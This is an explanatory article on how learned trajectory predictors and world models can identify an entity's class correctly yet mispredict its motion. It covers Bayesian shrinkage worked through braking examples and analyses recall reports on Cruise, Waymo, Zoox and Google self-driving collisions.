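# Right category, wrong dynamics in learned predictive models

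## What does it mean to get the category right and the dynamics wrong?

In March 2023 a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car's software had recognised that the bus could bend in the middle, but predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front section, which had passed out of view, and the car braked too late.

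A predictive model gets the category right and the dynamics wrong when it identifies an entity correctly but mispredicts its behavior because it relies on how things in that category usually behave. The category is the label the model assigns to an entity, such as bus, pedestrian or rubber ball. The entity's dynamics are the rule by which its state changes over time, including how it responds to forces, other agents and its own goals. Members of one category can have quite different dynamics. For example, a loaded truck and an empty one need different distances to stop.

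The two trucks would often look the same in a photograph. Mass, friction and a driver's intention are latent parameters, which are properties that affect behaviour but can't be seen in any single view. An observer has to infer them from calibration evidence, which is observed behaviour of this particular individual or environment, such as how long the truck took to slow at the last light.

### What a predictive model takes in and puts out

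Three kinds of model matter here. A trajectory predictor forecasts the future positions of road users or other moving things from their recent motion and surroundings. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a whole environment will evolve, often given an action. For example, it might predict what a camera will show after a robot arm pushes a cup. An agent model represents another agent's beliefs, goals or policy (its rule for choosing actions) to predict what that agent will do.

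*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) includes 250,000 traffic scenarios recorded by self-driving cars in six US cities. Each scenario lasts eleven seconds and comes with a map of the lanes and crosswalks. The data give the category of every road user the car tracked, and its position, heading and velocity ten times a second. A trajectory predictor receives the first five seconds and has to forecast the other six.

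The model outputs a probability distribution over futures. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes it as P(Y | X, C), the probability of a future trajectory Y given the observed trajectory X and the context C. A single predicted path would be inadequate because a car approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on after the same five seconds of driving, and the average of those paths may be one that no driver would take. In practice, a model usually outputs a few candidate trajectories, six in one of the standard Argoverse tests.

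Researchers score a forecast by its distance from what happened. With pₜ for the true position at step t, p̂ₜ for the predicted one and T for the number of steps, the two usual measures are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE):

ADE = (1/T) × the sum of ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖ over t = 1, …, T

FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

Suppose a model forecasts that a car will stand still for six seconds, but it moves off at a steady 2 metres per second. The FDE is 12 metres and the ADE, at ten steps a second, is 6.1 metres. When a model produces several candidate forecasts, Wilson and colleagues score only the best one and call the scores minADE and minFDE. These scores can hide this kind of error. If five candidates show the car standing still and a sixth, with a probability of 2%, shows it moving off, the minFDE will be low, but a self-driving car that planned around the five likely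 candidates would still be badly wrong about where the other car will be.

Learned predictors are usually compared with a constant-velocity baseline, which assumes the entity keeps its present speed and direction. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) computed it by repeating a pedestrian's last measured displacement for every future step. On two standard pedestrian datasets, the baseline had an average ADE of 0.39 metres, against 0.44 and 0.45 for two leading neural networks of the time. It did worse than a simple recurrent network on scenes that Wilson and colleagues selected for unusual motion, with an FDE of 17.44 metres against 8.28. But in *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated encounters between emergency vehicles and ordinary traffic, and none of the seven learned predictors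 they tested beat constant velocity on average.

The baseline is a useful comparison because it does not use class, so its errors cannot come from relying on class. However, Zhu and colleagues ran the predictors as released, without retraining them on the simulator's data, so distribution shift alone (a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on) could explain why the predictors lost to the baseline.

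*Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents* (de Almeida, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that take an agent's class as an input. Each network turns the class label into a vector and joins it to the features computed from the agent's motion. Adding the label usually helps. In a mock industrial hall where people had roles such as carrying a box or visiting alone, adding the role cut one network's average displacement error (ADE) from 0.72 to 0.67 metres. In footage of a university campus, the same network's error fell only from 34.62 to 34.19 pixels, and another network got slightly worse. The label is real evidence about how an agent will move, but problems arise with individuals for whom it is a poor guide.

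### A three-part criterion

An error counts as right category, wrong dynamics when three conditions hold:

1. The class that the model assigned is correct.
2. Supplying the true label would not remove the error.
3. Supplying the individual's true dynamics, or evidence of them that the model could use, would reduce it.

The second condition differs from the first because some predictors receive a set of class probabilities instead of a single label. Suppose the object is a bus, and the perception software gives 55% to "bus" and 45% to "truck". Its best guess is right, but the forecast may be partly a forecast for a truck. If telling the predictor that the object is certainly a bus repairs the forecast, the fault is in the classification.

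In the third condition, "true dynamics" has to mean the rule by which this individual moves, not the path it went on to take. Giving a model the actual future would remove every error, so it would prove nothing. The condition does allow information such as the individual's mass, the fact that something is pulling it, or a record of how it behaved before the forecast began.

A model that misclassifies an object fails the first condition. In March 2018 a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her label among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The software predicted an object's goal largely from its label, so it predicted that a "bicycle" in a traffic lane would travel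 along that lane, but she was walking across it.

The label "other" in that system illustrates a different problem, because the model has no correct class to assign and so cannot get the category right. The software assigned no goal to objects with this label and assumed they would stay where it had last detected them.

A wrong measurement of position or speed can also produce a bad forecast for an ordinary member of a class. Schöller and colleagues point out that their baseline is sensitive to noise. An error of 10 centimetres in the last displacement, repeated over their twelve steps, becomes 1.2 metres. Correcting it takes a better measurement, and knowing more about the pedestrian's gait would not help. The Cruise bus is a borderline case. Cruise called the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable, and according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), things went wrong partly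 because the software took the hidden front section to be still moving forward.

Unpredictable behaviour is the hardest to separate. Schöller and colleagues describe a pedestrian's sudden sharp turn, which they judge unpredictable from the person's earlier motion. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance, and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. But whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion in enough detail.

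*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data one can collect. It constructs a case in which no amount of training data reveals a hidden quantity, but a single observation made under other conditions reveals it exactly. A ball's mass can be such a quantity, since a million more pictures of similar balls at rest would leave it unknown, while one measured push would settle it. "Nobody could have predicted it" therefore has to mean that nobody could have done so with the evidence available at the time, and anyone who claims that an error meets the third condition should specify that evidence.

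### Four invented cases

A car stands at the kerb with its front wheels on the lift of a tow truck. The model correctly labels it a car and forecasts that it will stay where it is, as parked cars do, but the tow truck then pulls it away. If they leave at 2 metres per second, the forecast is off by the 12 metres worked out above. Repeating the correct label would not fix the forecast. If the model also had the information that the truck was towing the car, it could use the truck's forecast for both.

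The next example is a hollow bowling ball at the top of a ramp. A solid ball that rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ accelerates at (5/7)g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and a thin hollow shell accelerates at (3/5)g sin θ, regardless of weight. The hollow ball therefore travels 16% less far in the same time. A model that predicts the motion of a solid ball meets all three conditions. It isn't a bad model if it had only a photograph to go on, since almost all bowling balls are solid and that was the right bet. The criterion only identifies where an error comes from, so meeting it doesn't mean the model is at fault. But once the ball has rolled for a second or so, the shortfall may be measurable, and a model that keeps predicting a solid ball after that is failing to use calibration evidence.

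Whether "cyclist" is the right label for a person pushing a bicycle depends on how the category is defined. If it means a person riding, the label is wrong and this is misclassification. If it covers anyone with a bicycle, the label is right, but the dynamics are those of someone on foot. In the *nuScenes* street data (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2020), moving bicycles average 4 metres per second and moving pedestrians 1.3, so a forecast at the typical bicycle speed would get 2.7 metres further ahead of a typical walker every second.

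Finally, a driver sneezes and swerves. The class is right and the label would not help. Knowing the driver's true dynamics would not help either, because until the sneeze this driver behaved like any other and nothing outside the car gave warning. The error therefore fails the third condition. If the car had been weaving for the past minute, the error would meet that condition, because a forecast of ordinary lane-keeping would have disregarded evidence about this driver.

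### The choice of classes

The cyclist's case generalizes to other classes. A model whose list of classes includes "truck" makes a dynamics error if it forecasts that a truck on a tow bar will steer through a bend as if someone were at the wheel. Suppose we add "towed truck" to the list and the model makes the same forecast for the same scene. If it still answers "truck", the error is now a classification error, because the model has picked the wrong class.

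Whether an error counts as right category, wrong dynamics depends on the set of classes. No errors of this kind remain if each individual in each condition has its own class. With a single class called "thing", misclassification is impossible, so every such error is one of dynamics. A report of this failure therefore means very little unless it first specifies the classes.

The category lists in use are coarse. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset* documentation lists vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and other as the classes for Waymo's motion data. Caesar and colleagues annotated 23 classes, including separate ones for "bendy" and rigid buses, but merged those two into "bus" when they cut the list to ten for their detection task, because some classes had only a handful of examples. Zhu and colleagues label every vehicle a "Car" for detection, including the ambulance. A model that used those labels and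 expected the ambulance to stop at a red light would have the right category and the wrong dynamics. If the list had a class for emergency vehicles answering a call, the same mistake might be one of classification.

The lists of classes also do not always match differences in motion. De Almeida and colleagues found that labels helped least for people visiting in a group, and they suspect this is because such people move in a less structured way. They warn that a dataset's classes may not each have a distinct motion pattern, and propose deriving classes from the trajectories instead.

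Finer classes would convert some dynamics errors into classification errors that a better classifier could fix. But a rare class gives a model little to learn from. Cars made up 1.1% of the campus data that de Almeida and colleagues used, and one network's ADE on them was 8.44 pixels with a standard deviation of 7.48. The feature that distinguishes the new class also has to be visible. A tow bar is visible in an image, but worn brakes are not. A class called "truck with worn brakes" would only rename the latent parameter, because the model would still have to observe the truck braking before it could apply the label.

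## Why can a class outweigh what the model has observed?

A model may observe a truck with worn brakes stop several times and still predict that it will brake like an average truck. The model has evidence of both how trucks usually brake and how this one has braked, but the second can have very little effect on the prediction.

### How class enters a forecast

Some predictors receive the class as a label, like the networks that de Almeida and colleagues tested. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) supplied the full list of class probabilities instead. In a scene with a pedestrian and several cars, they set every agent's probability of being a pedestrian to 100%. The network then predicted that the cars would move at walking speed, although it still received their true recent positions and velocities. This shows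 that a class input can override observed motion, though it isn't a case of right category, wrong dynamics, because the cars were labeled incorrectly.

Other predictors have a separate output stage, or head, for each class. Ivanovic and colleagues built one for comparison. Its head for vehicles used a "unicycle" model, which can turn and change speed but moves only in the direction it is facing. This restriction is sensible for almost every car on the road, but it prevents the head from representing a car sliding sideways on ice, however long the slide has lasted.

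A third method uses class-specific motion templates. The developers of the Motion Transformer, a leading predictor on Waymo's benchmark, grouped the endpoints of recorded trajectories into 64 typical destinations each for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction*, 2025). The network starts from these points and refines them to fit the scene. The predictor described in *MGTR* (2023) also clusters its goals separately for each type of agent.

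A model can also condition on class implicitly. A world model that generates video may receive no label, but if the rubber balls in its training footage nearly always bounced, the appearance of a rubber ball may be enough to make it generate a bounce. *TAILOR* (2026) tested image and video generators on regular, unconventional and impossible interactions between objects, and performance fell consistently from the first group to the last. This is consistent with *TAILOR*'s interpretation that the models rely on which things usually occur together, but unusual interactions may also be harder to depict. Implicit conditioning is harder to study because there is no label that a researcher can change while leaving everything else alone.

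### What a correct class leaves open

Probability theory lets us split any forecast into a part about class and a part about motion:

p(future | history) = Σ_c p(c | history) p(future | c, history)

The first factor is the probability that the entity belongs to class c, given everything the model has observed. The second is the probability of a particular future if the entity belongs to c. The sum runs over all classes. Ivanovic and colleagues' predictor with separate heads computes this sum almost literally. Each head produces a distribution over futures, and the perception system's class probabilities determine how much each head contributes.

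Suppose the first factor is perfect, so the model correctly gives "truck" a probability of 1. The terms for all other classes disappear, and the forecast is p(future | truck, history). The correct classification does not constrain this second factor, which could be an excellent forecast for this truck or could be based on the wrong assumption that it has good brakes and is on a dry road.

The formula is always true. Errors arise when a model uses the history to identify the object but uses it too little in the second factor, so that p(future | c, history) becomes close to p(future | c). Uber's test software did something like this when it chose an object's goal largely from its label. Most learned predictors keep the object's current position and velocity, but they are more likely to lose what the history implies about latent parameters.

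If θ is the latent parameter, such as how hard a vehicle can brake, the second factor is itself an average over the possible values of θ:

p(future | c, history) = ∫ p(future | θ, c, history) p(θ | c, history) dθ

By Bayes' rule, p(θ | c, history) is proportional to p(history | θ, c) × p(θ | c). The last term is the prior, the distribution of θ that the model uses for class c before observing this individual. If the prior is narrow, the history can hardly change the model's estimate of θ.

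### A worked example with braking

The effect of a narrow prior is easiest to calculate when all the distributions are normal. Let θ be a car's typical braking in m/s². Across the class, θ has mean μ and standard deviation τ. We observe the car braking n times, and each observation equals θ plus noise with standard deviation σ. The noise includes measurement error and variation between stops. Let x̄ be the average of the observations.

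Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observations gives a distribution for θ whose logarithm is, apart from a constant,

−(θ − μ)²/(2τ²) − n(θ − x̄)²/(2σ²)

This is quadratic in θ, so the result is another normal distribution, and its mean is the value at which the derivative is zero:

(θ − μ)/τ² + n(θ − x̄)/σ² = 0

Solving for θ gives the estimate

θ̂ = w x̄ + (1 − w) μ, where w = nτ²/(nτ² + σ²)

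The weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the individual, and the rest comes from the class. It increases with more observations and more variation within the class, and decreases with more noise.

Now take some invented numbers. The class brakes at 3 m/s² on average, four observations of this car average 6, and σ is 1. If members of the class really do vary with a standard deviation of 1, then w = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A model that has learned τ = 0.2 gives the same four observations a weight of 0.16/1.16, or about 0.14. The distance that a car needs to stop from speed v is v²/(2θ), so at 15 metres per second the forecasts are:

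| Basis of the forecast | Weight on this car (w) | Estimated braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class average only | 0 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Both, with τ = 0.2 | 0.14 | 3.4 | 33 |
| Both, with τ = 1 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21 |
| This car's average only | 1 | 6.0 | 19 |

The two models in the middle rows have the same class, class average and four observations. They differ only in the assumed variation between cars, yet their forecasts are 12 metres apart. A vehicle following this car and using the 33-metre forecast would plan for the car to travel farther than it probably will.

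The model with τ = 0.2 would need 100 observations to reach a weight of 0.8. Frames from a video of a single stop wouldn't count as 100 observations, because anything unusual about that stop would affect every frame.

A neural network trained to minimise squared error approximates the average outcome for each input. In this example that average is θ̂, with the τ of the training data, so the network approximates θ̂ without storing τ or calculating w. If the cars in the training data varied little, a network that learned from them perfectly would behave like the second row of the table.

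### Why training can produce a narrow prior

The simplest cause is that the training data contain too little unusual behaviour. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that every dataset is finite and captures only a narrow part of real-world behaviour. A model trained on a year of gentle driving in dry weather would learn a small τ for braking, which would be correct for that year.

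Rarity also matters when the unusual cases are in the data. Suppose one of two possible rules of motion was 16 times as common in training as the other. By Bayes' rule, the observations have to favour the rare rule by more than 16 to 1 before it becomes the more probable one. This threshold is right if the common rule is also 16 times as common where the model is used, but too high if the rare cases were underrepresented in training only because they were harder to film. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, report a bias of this kind towards common rules in simulated collisions. Their method has a setting that raises or lowers the threshold. When that setting is zero, training frequency has no direct influence on which rule the method selects.

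The training objective adds to the problem. Most predictors learn by reducing their average error, and *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) writes this average as

R = Σ_z p(z) r(z)

where p(z) is how often a pattern of scene and motion z occurs, and r(z) is the model's expected error on it. A rare pattern can have a huge error and barely affect R. Imagine that one forecast in 10,000 is for a parked car that a truck is about to tow away, and that the model gets each of these wrong by 12 metres. Together they add 1.2 millimetres to the average error. If the other forecasts are wrong by a metre on average, improving them by 1% would reduce the average by about 10 millimetres, so training would favour that over learning about tow trucks. Demmler and colleagues note that predictors which compute trajectories directly, without templates, tend to produce the dominant kinds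 of motion in their training data for a similar reason.

A model may also learn to disregard history because appearance already predicts well enough. In the braking example, the expected squared error is τ² for a model that uses only the class and τ²σ²/(nτ² + σ²) for one that correctly combines the class with observations. With τ = 1, using the four observations reduces the error from 1 to 0.2. With τ = 0.2, the error falls only from 0.04 to about 0.034. This improvement is about 145 times smaller, so a network trained on the more uniform cars gains very little accuracy by learning how braking history works.

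Finally, the history may be too short to contain the relevant evidence. In the Waymo benchmark that Demmler and colleagues used, the model receives one second of motion and forecasts the next eight. A car that doesn't brake during that second provides no observations of its braking, so n is zero however many frames the model receives. Xiao and colleagues deliberately built the same situation into their test. The model receives half a second of an object's motion before any collision, when bouncy and non-bouncy objects move identically, so the evidence about bounciness has to come from a separate video. A network trained only on short histories may correctly learn that they contain no information about braking. It might then be unable to use a longer history, even if the car's tracking system had followed the vehicle ahead for several minutes.

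### Bad luck or a bad prior?

A good prior also produces errors. If the car in the example really brakes at 6 m/s², the model with the correct τ of 1 still underestimates it by 0.6. That estimate was still the best available, because only about one car in 740 in such a class brakes that hard, and four noisy observations averaging 6 more often come from a car that brakes somewhat less hard.

We can't tell from one error whether a prior was unlucky or too narrow; we need errors from many members of the class. After four observations, a model with an assumed τ of 0.2 has a stated uncertainty of about 0.19 m/s² (the standard deviation of its estimate). If the true spread is 1, its typical error will be about 0.86 m/s², more than four times that uncertainty. An unlucky model also makes some large errors, but across the class they are about as frequent and as large as its stated uncertainty implies.

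A narrow prior can be worse than no prior. When the true spread is 1, the expected squared error after four observations is 0.2 for the correct weighting, 0.25 for a model that uses only the car's own average, and 0.75 for the model that assumes τ = 0.2.

### The case for class-based prediction

Classes are still useful. When a car first comes into view, n and w are both zero, and the class average is the only estimate of its braking. The self-driving car has to decide how much room to leave before it has seen the other car stop four times.

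The class remains useful for a while after that. With τ and σ both equal to 1, adding the class to a single observation halves the expected squared error. With four observations, adding the class reduces that error by only a fifth.

Efron (2010) gives a well-known example from baseball in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*. Early in the 1970 season, 18 players had each batted 45 times. To predict their averages for the rest of the season, the statistician Carl Morris moved each player's average so far most of the way towards the group's average of 0.265. He used the James–Stein estimator, which is essentially the formula above with μ and w calculated from the players' data. The total squared error was less than a third of what it would have been if he had used each player's own average as the prediction. In his *Rejoinder* (2010), Efron wrote that relying entirely on direct evidence is "an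 unaffordable luxury" in large analyses, though he warned that indirect evidence can be dangerous.

De Almeida and colleagues found similar evidence for moving agents. One of their predictors maps how fast and in which direction people usually move at each location. Making a separate map for each role in their mock industrial hall reduced the average displacement error from 0.87 to 0.80 metres, and from 0.92 to 0.72 metres for people carrying a bucket. When the researchers trained on only a tenth of the data, these maps were more accurate than the neural networks. A robot that has just arrived in a new building has similarly little data.

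Demmler and colleagues tested an even stronger assumption about a class, that vehicles follow the lanes. They replaced the 64 fixed vehicle templates with 64 points chosen from the places each car could reach by permitted routes within eight seconds. This reduced the minFDE for vehicles at eight seconds from 2.63 to 2.57 metres. But the new model did worse than the original on vehicles that ended up more than about 1.5 metres from any permitted route, and it failed to predict an illegal U-turn. A mixture of lane-based and fixed templates predicted the U-turn and reduced the minFDE slightly further, to 2.55 metres. In this case, at least, the mixture kept most of the benefit of the class assumption without excluding unusual vehicles.

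### Exceptional individuals

The baseball method also did badly on an unusual player. Roberto Clemente had the highest early average of the 18 players, 0.400. The James–Stein estimate for him was 0.294, but he hit 0.346 over the rest of the season. Efron calls this the Clemente problem, where low total error can hide poor predictions for genuinely unusual individuals. Clemente's early average was about as far off as the estimate, but too high. The method gave his record a weight of about 0.21, and in hindsight the best weight was 0.6.

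This happens because the formula for w contains n, τ and σ but not x̄, so a player far from the group gets the same weight as one close to it. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to the combination of a normal prior and squared error. They note that increasing τ wouldn't solve it, because that would reduce the group's influence on ordinary players too. They recommend a prior with heavier tails, under which extreme individuals are rare but not nearly impossible. With one such prior, the Cauchy distribution, the group's influence fades as the individual's record moves further from it. Their heavy-tailed models pulled extreme players less towards the average and reduced prediction error by up to 7%.

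In the braking example, replacing the narrow normal prior (τ = 0.2) with a Cauchy prior that has the same median and quartiles raises the estimate after the same four observations from 3.4 to about 5.8. The disadvantage is that four readings of 6 from a faulty sensor would raise the estimate just as much.

The map-based predictor of de Almeida and colleagues works in a similar way. At each step it moves the person's speed towards the typical speed on the map by a fraction e^(−βd²) of the difference d between them. With their setting of β = 5, a speed that differs from the map's by 0.2 metres per second moves 82% of the way towards it. For a difference of 1 metre per second, the fraction is less than 1%, so an unusual current speed stays almost unchanged. This would not help with a car that is driving normally but has unusual brakes, because its current speed gives no sign of them.

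### The reference class problem

These calculations all assume that we know which class to use. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem, which John Venn described in the nineteenth century. The same vehicle is a car, a taxi, a vehicle on a wet road and a vehicle that has braked hard four times today. Hard braking has a different frequency in each class, so the probability we assign to this vehicle braking hard depends on which class we choose.

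Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But the classes of taxis and vehicles on wet roads overlap, and neither contains the other. The narrowest class of all contains only this vehicle. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real obstacle to giving probabilities for individuals is choosing a reference class rather than an interpretation.

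Efron found the problem in a study of brain scans that compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. When he analysed the front half of the brain separately, 281 locations showed a significant difference. When he analysed the whole brain together, only 198 did. Both analyses used the same measurements, and the line between front and back was arbitrary.

Observing the individual makes the choice of class matter less. Suppose the car in the example is also a sports car, and that sports cars brake at 5 m/s² on average, again with a spread of 1. The two classes give estimates of 3 and 5 before any observations, and 5.4 and 5.8 after four observations averaging 6. If the model instead assumes a spread of 0.2 for both classes, the estimates are still 1.7 apart after the four observations. A model with narrow priors therefore also depends much more on someone having chosen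 the right list of classes.

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference in people and call it category-based induction. In 1994, Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found that when people were unsure which category an object belonged to, they usually based their predictions on the most likely one and ignored the others, which is equivalent to keeping only one term of the sum in the formula.

In an earlier experiment, published in 1983, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine exploring an unfamiliar island and finding a single example of something new. People who read that one sample of an unknown element conducted electricity concluded that nearly all of it would. Those who read that one member of an unknown tribe was obese drew a much weaker conclusion about the rest of the tribe, but they generalised readily from one member's skin colour. They assumed that some properties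 vary more than others, even within the same class. A predictive model has to make the same distinction, since cars of the same model are almost identical in width but their drivers can brake very differently.

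## What do collisions involving self-driving cars show?

Most public evidence of this failure on real roads comes from recall reports, which companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they decide that a product has a safety defect. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company has often already installed on its whole fleet. Some reports describe what the software predicted and what the other vehicle did instead, so we can apply the three-part criterion to them, although we often can't tell whether every part is met.

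### The articulated bus

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists the conditions required for its software to make the error. The car's sensors had to detect both sections of an articulated vehicle before the rear section completely blocked their view of the front. The vehicle then had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. All of this happened on 23 March 2023, when a city bus pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise car and then braked. The car hit the bus at about 10 mph.

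The software had correctly classified the vehicle as a bus that could bend, which is a finer class than many systems use, so supplying the true label would have changed nothing. A vaguer label might even have helped. A model that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle would have had to forecast from that section, which it could detect and which was slowing, instead of from the hidden front section.

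Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the bus is moving at 5 metres per second when its front disappears, and then slows at 2 m/s². One second later, the rear is moving at 3 metres per second and will travel another 2.25 metres in the 1.5 seconds it takes to stop. A forecast that still uses the front's old speed moves the rear 7.5 metres in those 1.5 seconds, which is 5.25 metres too far. The constant-velocity baseline, applied to the rear alone, moves it 4.5 metres, which is 2.25 metres too far, and each new measurement of the rear lowers the speed the baseline uses.

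The third condition, that the individual's true dynamics would reduce the error, is harder to judge. The rear of a bendy bus follows its front, as this one's did. The software applied this correct rule to a wrong estimate of the front's motion, so on a strict reading the error was about a hidden state. But the front's motion can also be inferred from the rear's, because a slowing rear means the front is slowing too. The software apparently used the joint only to predict the rear from the front, so an expectation about articulated vehicles outweighed the observed motion of this one. This bus was typical, but the error arose by the same mechanism as right category, wrong dynamics.

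The error was also hard to find by testing. Cruise wrote that its cars met buses like this every day and had no other collision of this kind in over a million driverless miles. In its simulations, even very similar situations rarely led to a collision, because the outcome depended on the car's speed, its position and exactly when the bus slowed. Including many articulated buses in a test set would probably not have been enough to reveal the problem.

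### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup's front wheels were turned to one side, so it travelled at a constant angle, with part of it sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes both as low-speed contacts between vehicles going the same way, with no injuries.

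Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. At least two class-based rules could have produced this forecast. One is that vehicles travel in the direction they face, which would predict that the pickup would move off at an angle. The other is that a towed vehicle swings back into line behind the vehicle towing it, which would predict that the pickup would clear the lane for the Waymo car. The recall report stresses that the pickup was "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle", which fits the towing rule better, but Waymo has not confirmed either rule.

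The label the software gave the pickup matters for the classification conditions. If the software had a class for towed vehicles but labelled the pickup an ordinary one, the correct label might have fixed the forecast. If it had no such class, or had already used it correctly, changing the label would not have helped. Waymo's documents show no sign of misclassification, but they don't include the label.

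The evidence for the third condition is better here than in any of the other collisions. The pickup kept the same angle and offset, and the tow truck was driving straight. The constant-velocity baseline would therefore have predicted that the pickup would stay at roughly the same offset, partly in the Waymo car's lane. The pickup's steady motion was the calibration evidence, and it contradicted the forecast for as long as the car tracked the pickup. Waymo hasn't disclosed how long that was.

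Within minutes of the first collision, a second car running the same software made the same error and hit the same pickup. Learning from the first car's mistake could have prevented the second collision only if the cars had a way to share what they learned that quickly. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later.

### Drivers who did not do what was expected

In the next three collisions, the latent parameter was a driver's intention, which is harder to infer than the angle of a pickup because drivers can change their minds.

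On 8 April 2025 an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had approached its lane from the side and stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that "incrementally encroaches" from a driveway and then halts. Above 40 mph, Zoox's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction, slowing and steering right, but the other car stayed in the shoulder lane.

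Zoox's descriptions of the approach differ. A company statement in Claims Journal (2025) refers to a vehicle that "slowly approaches perpendicularly and stops", but Quartz quoted a Zoox post about a car "quickly approaching the lane". The difference affects the third condition. A driver who creeps forward shows hesitation, which a model could use as evidence that the driver may wait. If the car came quickly and stopped at the last moment, its earlier motion suggested that it would not wait, and the stop may have been unpredictable. The recall report, which is the more precise document, supports the slow approach, but confirming this would require the measured speeds, which Zoox has not published.

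Zoox's complaint about confidence is also different from saying that the model chose the wrong outcome as most likely. Suppose that 80% of cars creeping out of driveways continue into the road. A model that assigns 80% to this outcome is correct even when a car stops, and a careful planner would leave enough room for the other 20%. If the model assigned 99%, the planner would have little reason to leave that room. One collision isn't enough to distinguish these models, but Zoox could also consult simulations and driving records when it called the confidence inaccurate.

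The company did not explain why the problem appeared only above 40 mph. One plausible reason is that stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 23 metres from 40 mph. At the lower speed, the robotaxi may have been able to correct the same wrong forecast and still stop in time.

A Cruise collision from June 2022 gives clearer evidence that a model should have assigned less confidence to its forecast. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), one of its cars was turning left across oncoming traffic when another vehicle approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, travelling at about 40 mph where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that the other vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the junction. The other vehicle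 instead left the lane, went straight and struck the car's rear right side.

Cruise argued that the vehicle's lane "reasonably indicated" a right turn, but the vehicle was going too fast to turn without braking sharply first. A vehicle rounding a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. With an assumed radius of 15 metres, a turn at 40 mph would need about 21 m/s², more than twice the acceleration due to gravity and far beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The turn therefore became less likely the longer the driver went without braking.

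This case meets the criterion if we treat the forecast as one about vehicles in right-turn lanes. The software had detected the other vehicle and its lane, but evidence about this particular driver should have weakened the expectation that a vehicle in that lane would turn. However, Cruise said the Cruise car faced two dangers and chose the one less likely to cause a serious crash. Braking could have been the right choice even if the software assigned a turn only a moderate probability, because a head-on collision would have been much worse. The July 2022 software update improved prediction, among other things, and Cruise determined that the new version would have taken a different path and avoided the collision.

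The oldest case, on 14 February 2016 in Mountain View, also involved a bus. A Google self-driving car had stopped behind sandbags near the kerb. As it moved back towards the centre of its lane at 2 mph, it hit the side of a bus passing at 15 mph. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), published when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project, explains that the car had detected the bus but predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* reports that Chris Urmson, who led the project, also said the car had tracked the bus.

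The human test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and expected it to slow down too. This makes it less likely that the evidence available at the time suggested the bus driver wouldn't yield. The engineers changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than other vehicles. Its predictions for buses are now based on a narrower class than vehicles in general, which should help with most buses. The change would not help with a driver who differs from other bus drivers, and it may make the car wait unnecessarily for one who is happy to yield.

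The 2016 Google collision and the towed pickup therefore need different remedies. Nothing suggests that the bus was unusual for a bus, so better statistics about buses could have improved the forecast. The pickup was unusual even for a towed vehicle, and its current motion was the most direct evidence of how it would move next.

### A fire engine in the oncoming lane

In August 2023 a fire engine collided with a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger at a San Francisco junction. The fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) reports that the car identified the emergency vehicle almost as soon as it came into view, and the siren as soon as it was distinguishable from the background noise. The fire engine's position in the oncoming lane made its path harder to predict. The car detected the risk and braked,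 but not in time to avoid the collision.

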